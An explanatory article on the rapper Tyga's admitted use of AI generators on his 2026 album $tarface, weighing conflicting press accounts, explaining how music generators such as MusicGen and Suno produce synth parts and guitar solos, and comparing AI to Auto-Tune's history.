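# Tyga's use of AI on his album $tarface

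## The album and what Tyga said about it

On 6 August 2026 the American rapper Tyga confirmed to VIBE, a hip-hop and R&B magazine, that he and his collaborators had used AI to make *$tarface*, a 1980s-style pop album he had released six days earlier. When the interviewer asked whether he had used programs like Suno, Tyga answered "For sure," according to 99.3 The Buzz's *Tyga Says He Used AI To Make New Album* (2026). He described AI as a tool that had supplied some synthesizer sounds and a guitar solo, and said the writing and vocals were his own.

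Suno is an AI music generator, a program that produces new audio from a prompt, which can be a written description, a recording or both. Some people use these programs to make a whole song, including the vocals. Others generate a single stem, which is one layer of a recording, such as the vocal, the drums or a guitar solo, and combine it with stems that people have played or sung. A recording is AI-assisted if it was made mainly by people but includes some generated parts. It is wholly AI-generated if the audio comes from a generator, with little or no human performance. By Tyga's account, *$tarface* is AI-assisted, and much of the dispute over the album has been about whether to believe him.

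### The rapper and his alter ego

Tyga, whose real name is Michael Ray Nguyen-Stevenson, comes from Compton, California, and was 36 when *$tarface* came out. He released his first album in 2008. He is best known for "Rack City" (2011) and "Taste" (2018), two rap singles that reached the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart. His album before *$tarface*, *NSFW* (2025), kept to his usual rap sound, with guests including Lil Wayne, Big Sean and Cher.

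*$tarface*, a pun on *Scarface*, is the name of both the record and the character Tyga plays on it. The 1983 film is about Tony Montana, a Cuban refugee who becomes a cocaine boss in Miami, and Tyga's character lives in a fictional early-1980s Miami of white suits, silk and nightclubs. XXL's *Tyga Has a New Alter Ego Named $tarface* described the Instagram posts that introduced him, in which he has a Jheri curl (a glossy permed hairstyle of the period) and wears leather vests and a lot of leopard print. Tyga mostly sings on the record instead of rapping. According to the album description on Apple Music's *Tyga* page, the character glumly counts his money, speeds down the interstate with drugs hidden in the dashboard, and shivers in July because a lover has turned cold. Apple's writer hears Madonna's "La Isla Bonita" in "Time Is Currency" and Bananarama's "Cruel Summer" in "Powdered Dreams."

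Tyga told People magazine that the album's sound was a tribute to his late mother, who loved the 1980s. "This was her era," he said, adding that they had bonded over the decade's music and films, in remarks reprinted in ABC Audio's *Tyga embraces a new sound with alter ego on '$TARFACE'* (2026). FODMAP Everyday (2026) quotes him telling VIBE that the work "connected me to my mother." In *$tarface Got Me Through a Long Road Trip*, the newsletter writer Eric Diep notes that she was of Vietnamese descent and wonders whether Tyga was influenced by Vietnamese new wave, a synthesizer-heavy style from 1980s California. The artists Tyga named to VIBE were Prince, Hall & Oates, Michael Jackson, Rick James, The Police and Tom Petty.

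Last Kings, Tyga's own label, released the album with the San Francisco company Empire on 31 July. It has ten songs and lasts about half an hour. The music site mxdwn and others call it his ninth studio album. That count includes the eight earlier albums he made under his own name, from *No Introduction* (2008) to *NSFW*, but excludes two collaborative albums, one with Chris Brown in 2015 and one with YG in 2023.

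"Lavish," a collaboration with Fenix Flexin, a rapper from the Los Angeles group Shoreline Mafia, is not on the album, though listeners had reason to expect it. By the start of July a preview had passed 13 million views, but it was still unclear to XXL whose single the song would be. A few days later, KHOP-FM's *Tyga Introduces $TARFACE With 80s-Inspired New Music* (2026) counted it as part of the new project. But Ratings Game Music's release-day review, *$TARFACE & Tyga* (2026), scores ten songs, from "Spinning in Circles" to "Last Forever," and "Lavish" is not one of them. Tyga told VIBE that the song "didn't fit the aesthetic" of the project and that a video for it would follow.

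### From the first single to *TMZ Live*

Tyga first came under suspicion through "Lavish." Listeners had been accusing Fenix Flexin of making his own 1980s-style hit, "Rubberz," with AI, which he denied in June and admitted on 7 August. *Tyga Says He Used AI in the Making of His New '$tarface'* (Galiher, 2026) recounts that people began to ask the same about Tyga once the two men turned up in a studio together. The first single, "Gave U Racks," followed on 3 July with the same bright synthesizers, and after the album came out some fans thought they could hear AI in its electronic sounds. Tyga told VIBE that he and Fenix Flexin had arrived at the style separately. He said that he was already deep into his 1980s material when Fenix Flexin came by, and that he had played some of it for him.

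The album's earlier publicity had, if anything, suggested that it was made without AI. The announcement of the first single promised warm analog synthesizers and vintage production techniques, and in it Tyga said that he didn't want modern drums or modern mixing. On release day ABC Audio reported, citing his People interview, that he had recorded with vintage equipment and studied *Purple Rain*, *Off the Wall* and *Scarface* to make the album sound as if it came from that period. None of this strictly contradicts what he told VIBE a week later, since an album can use an old synthesizer on one song and a generated one on the next. Still, anyone who read the July interviews would have assumed that he had used old equipment and would have had no reason to suspect AI.

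After the VIBE interview, the music publication Pitchfork gave the album zero out of ten, as Cowen reported on 12 August in *Tyga's AI-Assisted Album Earns Zero-Star 'Pitchfork' Review*. The singer Doja Cat also mocked Tyga on a livestream for making "an AI album." On 13 August he responded on *TMZ Live*, wearing 1980s clothes and holding a lit cigarette. According to TMZ's *Tyga Defends '$TARFACE' After Pitchfork's 0/10 Rating, Responds to Doja Cat Diss* (2026), he said he had used AI only for some synths and guitar solos, had spent three months in the studio, and had written every song and performed every vocal himself. He blamed the confusion on young people who had not read his original comments.

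Interlochen Public Radio's *Tyga and A.I. in music* (2026), the transcript of an NPR interview, gives a rather different history. In it, Pitchfork's news director, Alex Suskind, said that Tyga had at first been "pretty firm" in denying that he used AI. Suskind believed Tyga then changed his position in the VIBE interview "just ahead of the album drop." That timing is wrong, because AfroTech (2026) and 99.3 The Buzz both date the interview to 6 August, six days after the album came out on 31 July.

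The claim that Tyga initially denied using AI is neither proven nor disproved. Suskind did not quote the denial or say where Tyga had made it. In the VIBE interview Tyga said "I've never spoken on this with anybody," which would be odd if he had just spent weeks denying it in public. Complex's *Tyga Admits to Using AI on New Album* (2026) contrasts his openness with Fenix Flexin's denial and does not mention any reversal by Tyga. XXL reported that on 9 June, in the comments under a post about "Rubberz," Fenix Flexin wrote that he had "recorded same as all music I do." Suskind may have confused the two rappers, or he may have had in mind a remark by Tyga that other outlets did not report.

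### What he said AI did, and what he said it did not

In his most concrete comment to VIBE, Tyga recalled thinking in the studio, "I need some '80s synths for a certain part of this song," and that he needed a guitar solo "done ASAP." The reason he gave for using AI was speed, and the parts he described were small.

The extent of the AI use matters more on this album than it would on most. Synthesizers make sounds electronically, and their bright, artificial tone is much of what people mean when they call a record "eighties." Ratings Game Music, writing before Tyga had confirmed any use of AI, said that *$tarface* "lives and dies by its production" and that without its synths and cinematic textures the reviewer would have switched it off after one verse. Tyga's phrase "some '80s synths" could describe one keyboard line in one bridge or most of the album's synthesizers. It would be fair in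 the first case, but in the second it would greatly understate the role of AI, which would have made much of what the reviewer found worth hearing.

Tyga has consistently said that the vocals are his own. The press quotes his sentence from VIBE: "as far as the writing, all the vocals are all me." Taken literally, it covers only the singing, but 99.3 The Buzz and Diep took him to mean the writing as well, and on *TMZ Live* he clearly claimed both. His claim to have sung the vocals doesn't mean that they are unprocessed. Apple's description mentions an occasional vocoder, a device that shapes a synthesizer's tone to resemble a voice, and the launch publicity mentioned pitched vocals.

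"Writing" is the less precise of the two words. It certainly covers the lyrics and presumably the tunes he sings, but it may not cover the notes of the instrumental parts, because an AI generator normally determines the notes of a guitar solo. A person can set them by playing or humming a line and using the recording as a prompt, but Tyga has not said whether anyone did. He told VIBE that "we still created everything as a whole," which seems to describe the finished album rather than its individual parts.

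### How he defended it

Tyga first defended himself by arguing that nobody needs to know how he made the album. He said explaining it was "similar to a magician explaining how he does his tricks," and asked why people overexplain how they make good things. In his view, music is there to give an experience and a feeling, and anyone who does not like it can leave it.

Tyga then explained his method and defended it differently. He said AI is "where technology is going" and compared it to Auto-Tune, the software that moves a singer's recorded notes to a chosen pitch. People had objected to Auto-Tune too, he said, and "real artists took it and used it." But Auto-Tune needs somebody to have sung first. This defense is also hard to reconcile with his earlier one, that the method is none of the listener's business. If that is true, it should not matter whether the method is respectable, and if the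 method is as respectable as Auto-Tune, he had little reason to keep quiet about it until an interviewer asked. He gave a motive for his silence when he said he knew that people were "going to be mad."

Tyga also pointed to his record, telling VIBE that he has "15 years of hits" and that $tarface, as a separate artist, can do whatever he wants. On *TMZ Live*, he said he was not worried about a machine replacing him because his career proved he was better than anything a machine could create.

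Many outlets print the word "tool" in square brackets in Tyga's key sentence, which usually means an editor supplied or changed the word. This matters little because later in the same interview he says in his own words that there is nothing wrong with using technology "as a tool."

### Where the accounts conflict

In the quoted exchange, the interviewer brought up Suno as an example of a kind of program, and Tyga agreed, "For sure," that he had used that kind of program. Gazetteer SF's *Tyga's '$tarface' is full of the AI Fenix Flexin used* notes that he did not specify a service. Several reports, including one from 99.3 The Buzz, nevertheless state as fact that he used Suno, and Diep and FODMAP Everyday write much the same. They may well be right, since Tyga might have been expected to say so if he had never used Suno, but his answer would also have been true if his team had used a competitor.

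Ryan Tremblay is chief executive of Treblo, a competing generator that Fenix Flexin used for "Rubberz." He told Gazetteer SF on 13 August that he had run *$tarface* through the company's detection software and that most of the tracks were "probably or very likely" made with Treblo. His claim is consistent with Tyga's answer about programs like Suno, but not with Tyga's description of a few AI parts on an otherwise human record. Tremblay has a business to promote, and his tool gave only "medium confidence" when Gazetteer SF tried it on the opening song. He also acknowledged that some tracks have Tyga's real voice or human playing on them, which agrees with Tyga's account of the vocals.

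Tremblay also suggested that artists now use generators to make something like a demo, which people then turn into a human-made recording. If that happened here, it would make the distinction Tyga draws less clear, because musicians could have played an AI-generated part. Nothing Tyga has said confirms this or rules it out.

Sources differ on whether AI supplied one guitar solo or several. The Fader's *Tyga and Fenix Flexin are not beating the AI allegations* (2026) mentions "a guitar solo," as does Complex, while 99.3 The Buzz and TMZ mention solos. The singular comes from the VIBE quotation, in which Tyga is acting out a typical request rather than counting solos, so it is weak evidence that there was only one. TMZ's plural comes from a later interview in which he was trying to make the AI's share sound small, so he is unlikely to have exaggerated the number. There were probably several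 solos, though TMZ paraphrases him rather than quoting him.

The clearest error is in mxdwn's article, which drew on a report in the British magazine NME. It says Tyga clarified that "production on the album" and all the vocals were done without AI. But synthesizer parts and guitar solos are production, and the article had just quoted him saying that AI provided them. Complex also reports him as saying that his production team used AI. Someone probably replaced "writing" with "production" when repeating the quotation, since Galiher and Complex both print it with "writing."

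### What he left open

Tyga did not name the songs that contain AI-generated parts, as Complex noted at the time. He also did not say how many generated parts there are, how long they last, or whether or how they were edited. A producer can use a generated solo unchanged, or cut it up, add effects and keep only a few seconds.

It is also unclear who operated the program. Tyga says "we" throughout when he talks about the AI, and "me" when he talks about the vocals. Complex's mention of a production team fits that, but neither Complex nor the other outlets that reported the interview named anyone on the team. His previous album credited nineteen producers, including Tyga himself. The August press coverage of *$tarface* names no producer, engineer or guitarist, and its only account of the sessions is Tyga's own. Gazetteer SF asked Empire for comment and NPR asked Tyga's representative, but neither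 got an immediate answer. Apple's description of the album mentions synths and a vocoder but not AI.

Releasing the stems, the prompts and the history of whatever account the team used would settle most of this. Releasing only some of that material would settle less, because Fenix Flexin had posted a video of a production file to defend "Rubberz" two months before he conceded. Tyga told *TMZ Live* that *$tarface* had been an experiment and that he had not decided whether to use AI again. He acknowledged that the controversy had brought him plenty of publicity.

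## How a program makes a synthesizer part or a guitar solo

Tyga has not described how he or his team got their AI parts. This section therefore follows a typical request through a typical tool, which may differ from how Tyga made *$tarface*.

Suppose a producer has a nearly finished 1980s-style song at 128 beats per minute, with an eight-bar (15-second) gap for a guitar solo. The producer could hire a guitarist, or describe the solo to an AI music generator, pick the best result and fit it into the mix.

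### Learning from recordings

A music generator is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Long before a producer uses it, its developers train it on recordings. They have it predict missing pieces of each recording and adjust the numbers slightly whenever a prediction is wrong. After enough rounds, the network can produce plausible music that was not among the recordings.

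The best-documented example is MusicGen, which researchers at Meta released in 2023. It is old by the standards of the field, but *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk et al., 2023) gives nearly every setting. The researchers trained it on 20,000 hours of licensed music, made up of 10,000 tracks from an in-house collection and 390,000 instrumental tracks from the stock libraries Shutterstock and Pond5. The tracks came with written descriptions and labels such as genre and tempo, which the network used to learn to connect a phrase like "rock guitar" with a kind of sound. Each of the million training rounds used 192 excerpts of 30 seconds, which works out to about eighty passes through the whole collection.

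Good descriptions of music are harder to find than recordings. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) reports that developers often have language models write the missing captions. It also reports that most developers, including Suno, do not disclose what they trained on. Suno released its current models on 9 September 2026, so any Suno part on *$tarface* must have come from an earlier model. Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner* mentions a leak showing that the company trained its earlier models on audio scraped from YouTube, Deezer and other platforms. Record companies have sued over this kind of practice.

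### Turning sound into a short code

A digital recording is a list of measurements of a sound wave, called samples. MusicGen works with 32,000 samples a second in a single channel, so a 15-second solo is a list of 480,000 numbers. Some early neural networks generated audio one sample at a time, which was very slow. Most current generators work on a much shorter description of the sound, produced by a neural audio codec.

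A codec has an encoder, which turns a recording into a compact code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into sound. Engineers wrote the rules for MP3 encoders by hand, but developers train a neural codec on real recordings, adjusting its encoder and decoder until the output is as close as possible to the original.

MusicGen's codec divides the recording into frames of 640 samples. At 32,000 samples per second, that makes 50 frames a second. Each frame gets four codes, and each code is the number of an entry in a table of 2,048. The encoder first picks the entry closest to the whole frame. It then picks the entry in a second table that is closest to the remaining error, and does the same with two more tables. Modrzejewski and colleagues compare this to a sketch followed by finer and finer corrections. Together, the four tables allow about 17.6 trillion different frames.

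At 50 frames a second and 4 codes a frame, the 15-second solo takes 3,000 codes. Picking one entry out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so the whole solo fits into 33,000 bits, or about 4 kilobytes. Uncompressed, at the usual 16 bits a sample, the same audio would take up 960 kilobytes, about 233 times as much.

Newer codecs can use even fewer codes. The *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) describes one with a single code per frame, chosen from a table of 65,536 entries. Its developers also tried 25 frames a second instead of 50. They noticed no difference in the fidelity of the generated audio, but the music was better at 50. They suspect this is because the higher rate provides twice as many codes to learn from in the same recordings.

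| A 15-second solo as | Numbers needed | Bits for each | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-quality stereo | 1,323,000 | 16 | 2,646 kilobytes |
| Mono audio at MusicGen's sampling rate | 480,000 | 16 | 960 kilobytes |
| MusicGen's codes | 3,000 | 11 | 4.1 kilobytes |
| StepAudio 3's codes | 750 | 16 | 1.5 kilobytes |

### Producing a new part

MusicGen produces a solo much as a chatbot produces text, by predicting what comes next. For each new code, the network assigns a probability to every entry in the table of 2,048. The program then picks one of the 250 most likely entries at random, weighted by probability, and adds it to the sequence. Because of the random draw, the same prompt gives a different solo each time.

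Predicting the codes one by one would take 3,000 steps. Copet and colleagues cut this to about 750 by staggering the codes, so that in a single step the network predicts the first code of one frame, the second code of the frame before it, and so on. Modrzejewski and colleagues compare the pattern to a canon, in which each voice enters a little after the last. Staggering slightly reduces quality, because the network predicts codes at the same time even though they depend on one another.

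None of these codes stands for a musical note. At 128 beats per minute, a sixteenth note lasts about 0.12 seconds, which is roughly six frames or 23 codes, and its pitch, loudness and tone are mixed together in them. A listener can hear notes in the solo and a guitarist could write them down, but the program never had a list of them.

The main alternative to prediction is diffusion, which makes a part by gradually removing noise. Diffusion models usually work with a compressed version of the sound, stored as continuous numbers instead of table entries. Developers add random noise to compressed recordings and train the network to estimate that noise. To make a solo, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of the estimated noise at each step until music is left. All 15 seconds take shape together, and a longer part does not need more steps, although each step takes more computing.

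Many recent systems use a closely related method called flow matching. Developers draw a straight line from random noise to a real recording. A point a quarter of the way along the line is a mixture of three quarters noise and one quarter music. The network learns which direction to move from any point on such lines. To generate music, the program starts with noise and moves in the direction the network predicts at each point.

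Neither approach clearly makes better music. Modrzejewski and colleagues cite only one comparison that kept the training data and architecture the same, and in it prediction and flow matching each had advantages in quality, speed and control. Developers increasingly combine the two by having a language model write a rough plan of the song and a diffusion or flow model turn the plan into sound. This helps with long-range structure, but it can go wrong because the second model trains on clean plans taken from real songs and then works from the first model's imperfect ones.

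### Steering it toward the song

The program converts the producer's description into another set of numbers. In its *prompt guide* for the Lyria 3 generator, Google DeepMind advises users to think about genre, tempo and instruments, and to add detail for more control. A producer might ask for "a 1980s arena-rock guitar solo, A minor, 128 beats per minute, lots of reverb."

MusicGen strengthens the prompt's influence by computing each prediction twice, with the prompt and without it, and tripling the difference between the two. This works because the developers left out the prompt in a fifth of the training examples, so the network also learned to make predictions without one. Multiplying the difference by a larger number makes the music fit the prompt more closely but also makes the results more alike.

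A melody is hard to describe in words, so MusicGen also accepts a recording, such as someone whistling or humming. The program converts it to a chromagram, a chart of how strong each of the twelve notes of the scale is at each moment. It keeps only the strongest note at each moment because, when Copet and colleagues supplied the full chart, the model often just reconstructed the original recording.

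The chart is deliberately coarse. Each reading covers about half a second of sound, and a new one starts only every 0.13 seconds, which is longer than a sixteenth note in the producer's song. A person who hums a solo into MusicGen can therefore set the outline of the tune, but the program fills in any fast runs. If somebody on Tyga's team hummed a line first, their share of the solo would depend on how closely the tool followed it.

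The generator needs the song itself, because neither a description nor a hummed tune includes the chords and drums that the solo has to fit. *ACE-Step* (2025), a paper on an open music model, describes an add-on called StemGen that takes an existing track and either the name of an instrument or a short recording of one, and returns a stem that matches the track's harmony and rhythm. In the system described in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), users choose which existing stems to keep and supply example audio for the new ones. The model then generates the new stems to play over the existing ones, one section of the song at a time. Of the published designs, these two come closest to the kind of request Tyga described.

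Suno launched a similar product, Suno Studio, on 25 September 2025, before Tyga made the album. It is an editing program with a built-in generator, and Suno advertised vocals, drums and synths that "flow with your audio" (Suno, 2025). Suno's *Introduction to Studio* shows how to add a keyboard part to a finished song. The user adds a track, describes the part and gets two versions. They can then join the best sections of each into one performance, as producers have long done with several takes by a human player.

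### Getting the part into the mix

Once the codes are complete, the decoder turns them into sound. In MusicGen's case, 3,000 codes become 480,000 samples. The producer can then load the solo into editing software and work on it like any other recording, lining it up with the drums, adjusting its tone and loudness, and trimming whatever the song doesn't need.

If the producer generates a whole song but only likes its guitar solo, the producer has to separate the guitar from the finished mix. Suno's early tool only split a song into vocals and instruments, and Suno warned users in *Can I separate the vocals and instruments from my songs?* that "it may not sound perfect." This kind of separation tends to leave traces of the other instruments and a watery sound.

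Suno's *We’ve made improvements to Stem Separation* (11 June 2026) describes a program that generates a new guitar part to match the one in the mix, rather than cutting the original out. The tool also works on uploaded music, so a producer who uploads a recording of a real guitarist and extracts the guitar gets back a generated copy of the human performance. This makes it harder to count the AI parts on an album, because a stem can be AI-generated even though a person chose and played every note.

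The results are not always usable. According to Suno's *Advanced Stem Separation*, the automatic mode can split a song into as many as 12 stems but sometimes mislabels them. The most precise mode lets the user choose from nearly 100 instruments. If the user picks one that is not in the song, Suno may still charge for the attempt and return nothing useful.

A generated part can also enter a song as notes. The first version of Suno Studio could export stems as MIDI, a format that stores the pitch, timing and loudness of notes but no sound. A producer could generate a synthesizer line, convert it to MIDI and play it on another synthesizer, even one from the 1980s, since MIDI dates from 1983. The recording would combine a generated melody with the sound of a vintage instrument. This is another way the album's publicity and Tyga's later admission could both be true, although he has not said that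 he did this. The method would work less well for a guitar solo, because much of a solo's character comes from string bends, vibrato and picking, which MIDI captures poorly.

### What the newest systems do

Adding one part is a small task compared with what music programs can now do. Several open models, which anyone can download and run, produce full songs with vocals. *HeartMuLa* (2026) describes a model that makes songs of up to six minutes. *ACE-Step 1.5*, by Gong, Song and colleagues (2026), reports songs of up to ten minutes. Its model generates a full song in under two seconds on an A100, a data-center chip, or under ten on an RTX 3090, a graphics card for home computers. It beats most commercial models on the usual automatic measures, but Modrzejewski and colleagues note that the most common of those measures agrees only weakly with listeners' preferences.

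Tyga's explanation is believable because a generator could have given him a solo that quickly. A producer can also reject dozens of solos in an afternoon, so choosing between them probably takes longer than generating them.

Current systems can also replace one passage without changing the rest of the song. With a diffusion model, the producer marks the eight bars to replace, and the program regenerates only those, using the music on either side as a guide. ACE-Step 1.5 calls this "repainting." In Suno's v6 models, users can ask for such changes in plain language. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) gives the examples of having a gospel choir sing the chorus and of sampling a riff, isolating the guitar and building a beat around it. Shulman, Suno's chief executive, published this nearly six weeks after *$tarface* came out, so Tyga's team may not have been able to do all of this.

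Outsiders know far more about the open models than about the commercial ones. The developers of MusicGen, ACE-Step and HeartMuLa have published papers and released their models. Suno and its competitor Udio have not disclosed their architectures, and Modrzejewski and colleagues mark both as "undisclosed" in their comparison of more than a hundred systems. Suno's help pages describe the controls and the output, but not whether the program predicts codes, refines noise or does both. The figure of 3,000 codes applies to MusicGen, and a Suno solo of the same length may involve a very different number.

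### Whether 1980s pop is easier to generate

1980s pop may be easy for a network to imitate, because the many recordings of it share a small set of synthesizer sounds, drum machines and song structures, which would give the network plenty of consistent examples to learn from. Galiher wrote that the 1980s-style synths on "Lavish" and "Rubberz" were "very reminiscent of AI music," and Shulman uses "80s synthwave" in one of his sample prompts.

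This evidence is thin, though. A sample prompt shows only that Suno expects people to want the style, and Galiher's remark may only mean that many people have been generating it. Modrzejewski and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence. They found that the documented training collections under-represent most of the world's music, which favors Western pop over many other traditions but doesn't favor the 1980s over the 1990s.

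A steady tempo may even be harder to generate for 1980s music. Suno's *Studio* help pages give 1980s disco as an example of a style in which generated songs can drift in tempo, probably because the network learned from bands that sped up and slowed down a little as they played. Tyga was imitating something closer to synth-pop with a drum machine, which should drift less.

### Where it goes wrong

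Small tempo errors matter when a part has to fit an existing song. If the generator produces the solo at 127 beats per minute instead of 128, and the producer lines up the first note, the last one arrives about 0.12 seconds late, a full sixteenth note. Most listeners would hear that as sloppy playing. Suno acknowledges that new parts in Studio 2.0, its August 2026 version, can land slightly ahead of or behind the beat, and advises users to turn on the metronome and check each new part by itself. Suno's *How to use* page on extracting stems also offers "tempo-locked" files.

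A wrong key is even more obvious. Copet and colleagues point out that people are highly sensitive to notes that clash, which leaves a music generator little room for error. Asking for A minor in the prompt makes that key more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and even a solo in the right key can contain a note that clashes with the chord underneath. A generator that takes the whole track as input is much more likely to match the key and chords. The producer still has to listen through the result and, if one note is wrong in an otherwise good solo, may have to correct its pitch or generate the bar again.

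Sound quality can suffer too. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that decoders working from very compressed audio lose high frequencies and blur the stereo image. MusicGen's sampling rate rules out anything above 16,000 vibrations a second, while a CD reaches about 22,000. A solo played through a guitar amplifier contains little sound above that limit, but cymbals and bright synthesizers contain more. Listeners probably overlook slightly odd sound more easily in a synthesizer than in a guitar, because they don't expect a synthesizer to sound like anything in nature. Software that tries to detect AI music can look for some of these flaws, including ones that people don't notice.

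The hardest thing to get is one particular note. The producer may like everything about the solo except that the fourth note should be higher and last longer. No single code controls that note, so the producer can't simply edit it, and a new prompt may change the other notes as well. The producer can regenerate a short passage, though the note may still be wrong. The alternatives are to convert the part to MIDI and correct the note there, or to ask a guitarist to play the solo with the change. Studio 2.0 added the ability to generate audio from notes the user enters as MIDI, but Suno released it on 13 August, two weeks after the album.

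In *Introducing Studio 2.0*, Suno product manager Phipps (2026) writes that text prompts work well for finding inspiration but are "no substitute" for playing a part on a keyboard or recording an instrument. A producer who only needs something that sounds like a 1980s guitar solo can get it from a prompt within seconds, but may find it quicker to call a guitarist if they already have a particular solo in mind.

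## Whether it is like Auto-Tune

Complex quotes Tyga as saying that AI is "no different than when Auto-Tune came out." He was making a point about how people react to new tools, not claiming that the two programs do the same thing.

The remark has a good argument behind it. In the 2000s, singers and critics attacked Auto-Tune as a way for people who couldn't sing to pass as singers. Good artists used it anyway, and many listeners loved the results. If those critics were wrong to judge the method instead of the music, people who dislike AI may be making the same mistake. Someone who enjoys the guitar solo on *$tarface* hears the same notes whether a person or AI made them.

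Cowen, writing for Complex, called the comparison erroneous but didn't explain why. The obvious reason is that Auto-Tune alters a performance, while an AI generator can replace one. That difference alone doesn't refute Tyga, since people can be equally unfair to two very different tools. It matters if it gives people a reason to object to AI that didn't apply to Auto-Tune.

### How pitch correction works

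Auto-Tune works on a recording of one voice, or of one instrument playing a single note at a time. Its inventor, Andy Hildebrand, described the method in a patent, *Pitch detection and intonation correction apparatus and method*, which goes back to a 1997 application.

The program first has to find out what note the singer is singing. A sung note is a waveform that repeats, and its pitch is the number of repetitions per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Suppose the singer is at 430 Hz. In a recording with 44,100 samples a second, each cycle then lasts about 102.6 samples. To find that length, the program compares the latest stretch of the recording with the stretch just before it. For each possible length L, it in effect adds up the squared differences between the two:

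difference(L) = Σ (x_j − x_{j−L})²

Here x_j is one sample and x_{j−L} is the sample L places earlier. When L is exactly one cycle, the two stretches are almost identical and the sum is close to zero. To save computing, the program first searches a copy of the recording that keeps only one sample in eight. This search covers notes from about 50 Hz to 2,756 Hz, which is far above a soprano's high C. The program then follows the note in the full recording.

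Next it picks a target. The user chooses a key and a scale, and the program takes the closest note in that scale. Musicians measure the remaining error in cents, which are hundredths of a semitone:

error in cents = 1200 × log2(f / target)

If a singer is at 430 Hz and the closest permitted note is the A at 440 Hz, the error is 1200 × log2(430/440), or about −40 cents, which is a little under half a semitone flat. When all twelve notes are permitted, the program never has to move a voice more than 50 cents to reach the nearest one. A major scale has wider gaps, so the shift can reach 100 cents.

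To raise the note, the program reads through the recording 440/430, or about 1.023, times as fast. It would soon run out of audio, so it periodically jumps back and repeats one cycle. In one second, the singer produces 430 cycles and the program repeats ten of them to make 440. To lower a sharp note, it reads more slowly and drops cycles. Hildebrand described the output as "that same sound, except that it is in tune," with optional vibrato.

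The last setting is how fast the correction happens. Universal Audio's *Auto-Tune Realtime Advanced Manual* recommends 10 to 50 milliseconds for a natural sound, which leaves time for the small slides and wobbles that people expect in a voice. At zero, the program corrects every pitch the moment it detects it, which produces the robotic effect. If a singer slides from A up to B with the software set to C major and a speed of zero, the listener hears a steady A until the voice is halfway up, then a sudden B. Vibrato disappears too, because a voice that wavers 30 cents either side of A comes out as a steady A.

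Auto-Tune changes a voice's tone as well as its pitch. The McGill University music scholar Ben Duinker, in *Auto-Tune as instrument* (2025), compared a sung note before and after Auto-Tune and found that its tone, like its pitch, settled at once, which doesn't happen in a human throat. Larger pitch shifts also move the resonances of the singer's mouth, which sounds artificial too.

### From hidden repair to audible effect

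Hildebrand had made his money finding oil, with a company that interpreted underground soundings for Exxon. He later applied the same mathematics to music after a lunch companion jokingly asked for a machine that would let her sing in tune. The critic Simon Reynolds tells the story in a history excerpted in Bunk's *How Auto-Tune Revolutionized the Sound of Popular Music*. Hildebrand's company Antares released Auto-Tune in 1997 to fix notes without anyone noticing. In the patent he called instant pitch changes "objectionable" in a human voice, but he included the zero setting "just for kicks," as he told an interviewer. An early reviewer for the recording magazine Sound On Sound warned that tight settings made a voice seem to yodel "in a most unconvincing manner."

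Cher's "Believe" (1998) used that fault as a hook. Her co-producer Mark Taylor, working alone in the studio, treated only a few syllables at a time. He was so nervous about the result that he almost didn't play it to her, but she loved it. In *Recording Cher's 'Believe'* (Sillitoe, 1999), Taylor credited the sound to a vocoder pedal. The magazine later added a note saying that the producers had apparently been protecting a trade secret.

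Tyga's remark about magicians therefore has a respectable precedent, and so does his view that only the result counts. Taylor told Sillitoe that "the end result is what matters — not how you get there," though he was talking about cheap equipment. But Taylor kept quiet only about which machine had altered Cher's voice, since anyone could hear that one had. Tyga's listeners had no such obvious clue that a guitar solo might not have been played by a guitarist.

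T-Pain, a singer and rapper from Florida, made the zero setting his trademark on his 2005 debut album, *Rappa Ternt Sanga*. Several years of hits and ridicule followed. Duinker points out that critics often blamed Auto-Tune for a metallic distortion that came from other effects on T-Pain's voice. In 2009 Jay-Z released "D.O.A. (Death of Auto-Tune)" because he thought the effect had become an overused gimmick. The band Death Cab for Cutie wore blue ribbons to that year's Grammys to protest its use.

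T-Pain performed a set without Auto-Tune for NPR's Tiny Desk series in 2014, and in 2023 he released an album of covers in his natural voice. He told Michigan Public (2023) that the Tiny Desk set was a message to people who did not trust his singing.

By then the argument was largely over. In trap, the style of Southern hip-hop that Duinker studies, many vocalists now record with Auto-Tune already running, and one producer he quotes says it is "there by default." Reynolds mentions speculation that 99 percent of current pop uses it, and nobody seems to think the real figure is low. Antares referred to the "infamous" Cher effect in its Auto-Tune 5 manual, but the later Universal Audio manual uses the phrase "the signature vocal effect of popular music." Tyga has the history broadly right, though some musicians still object to particular uses. Brian Eno said in 2025 that he hated Auto-Tune when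 it made every voice sound the same.

### How far the comparison holds

Auto-Tune needs a performance to work on, whereas an AI generator can produce a guitar solo from a one-sentence text prompt. Duinker writes that the processed voice can be so far from the original that Auto-Tune almost seems to be creating sound, but he concludes that it isn't.

The singer also normally chooses the tune, and Auto-Tune only moves it to the nearest notes. But the software can also take its target notes from a keyboard, so a producer can play a melody and have the singer's voice pulled onto it. In that case, the producer chooses some of the notes instead of the singer. The notes of a generated solo usually come from the program, unless someone has hummed or played a line for it to follow.

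T-Pain could answer doubts about his singing by sitting down at a microphone and singing. Tyga could do the same for his vocals, and it would be good evidence for that part of his account. He could also hire a guitarist to learn the solo from the record, but that would only show that the guitarist can play it.

The recordings used to train the tool are a bigger problem for him. Hildebrand's method needs nobody else's music because it compares a voice with itself a fraction of a second earlier, while a generator has to learn from other people's recordings. When the singer SZA found out in June 2026 that hundreds of her songs had been used to train AI models, she said, "There's nothing you could ever say to me to make this okay," according to Cowen. No singer could have made that complaint about Auto-Tune in 2009. A developer can partly address it by licensing its training data, as Meta did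 for MusicGen. Tyga has not named his program, so it is unclear whether its developer did the same.

The two tools are more alike in that both can save labor. Duinker, drawing on the music scholar Catherine Provenzano, describes the original Auto-Tune as a labor-saving device that spared singers the strain of getting every note perfect. Studios and engineers presumably lost some paid hours too, because a singer who needs fewer takes needs less studio time. But the producer still needed a singer, whereas a generated solo can replace the player entirely. Tyga has not said whether he would otherwise have hired one.

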